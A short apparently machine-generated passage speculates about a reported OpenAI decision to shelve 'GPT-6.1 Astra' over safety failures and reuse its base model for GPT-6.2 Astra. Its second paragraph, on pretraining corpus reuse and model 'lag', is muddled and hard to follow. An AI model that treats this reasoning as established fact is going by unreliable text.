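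Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, says OpenAI planned to keep the "base architecture" and run more reinforcement learning on it for later GPT-6 models. The phrase probably means the trained base model rather than only its design, because more reinforcement learning makes sense only on a trained model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, but it is not public whether that model used the same base.

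If GPT-6.2 Astra reused GPT-6.1 Astra's pretraining corpus, it was trained on whatever OpenAI had left in that corpus. OpenAI had tested GPT-6.1 Astra before shelving it, so that model's lag did not change, but the corpus would have been used in a later release with its own lag.
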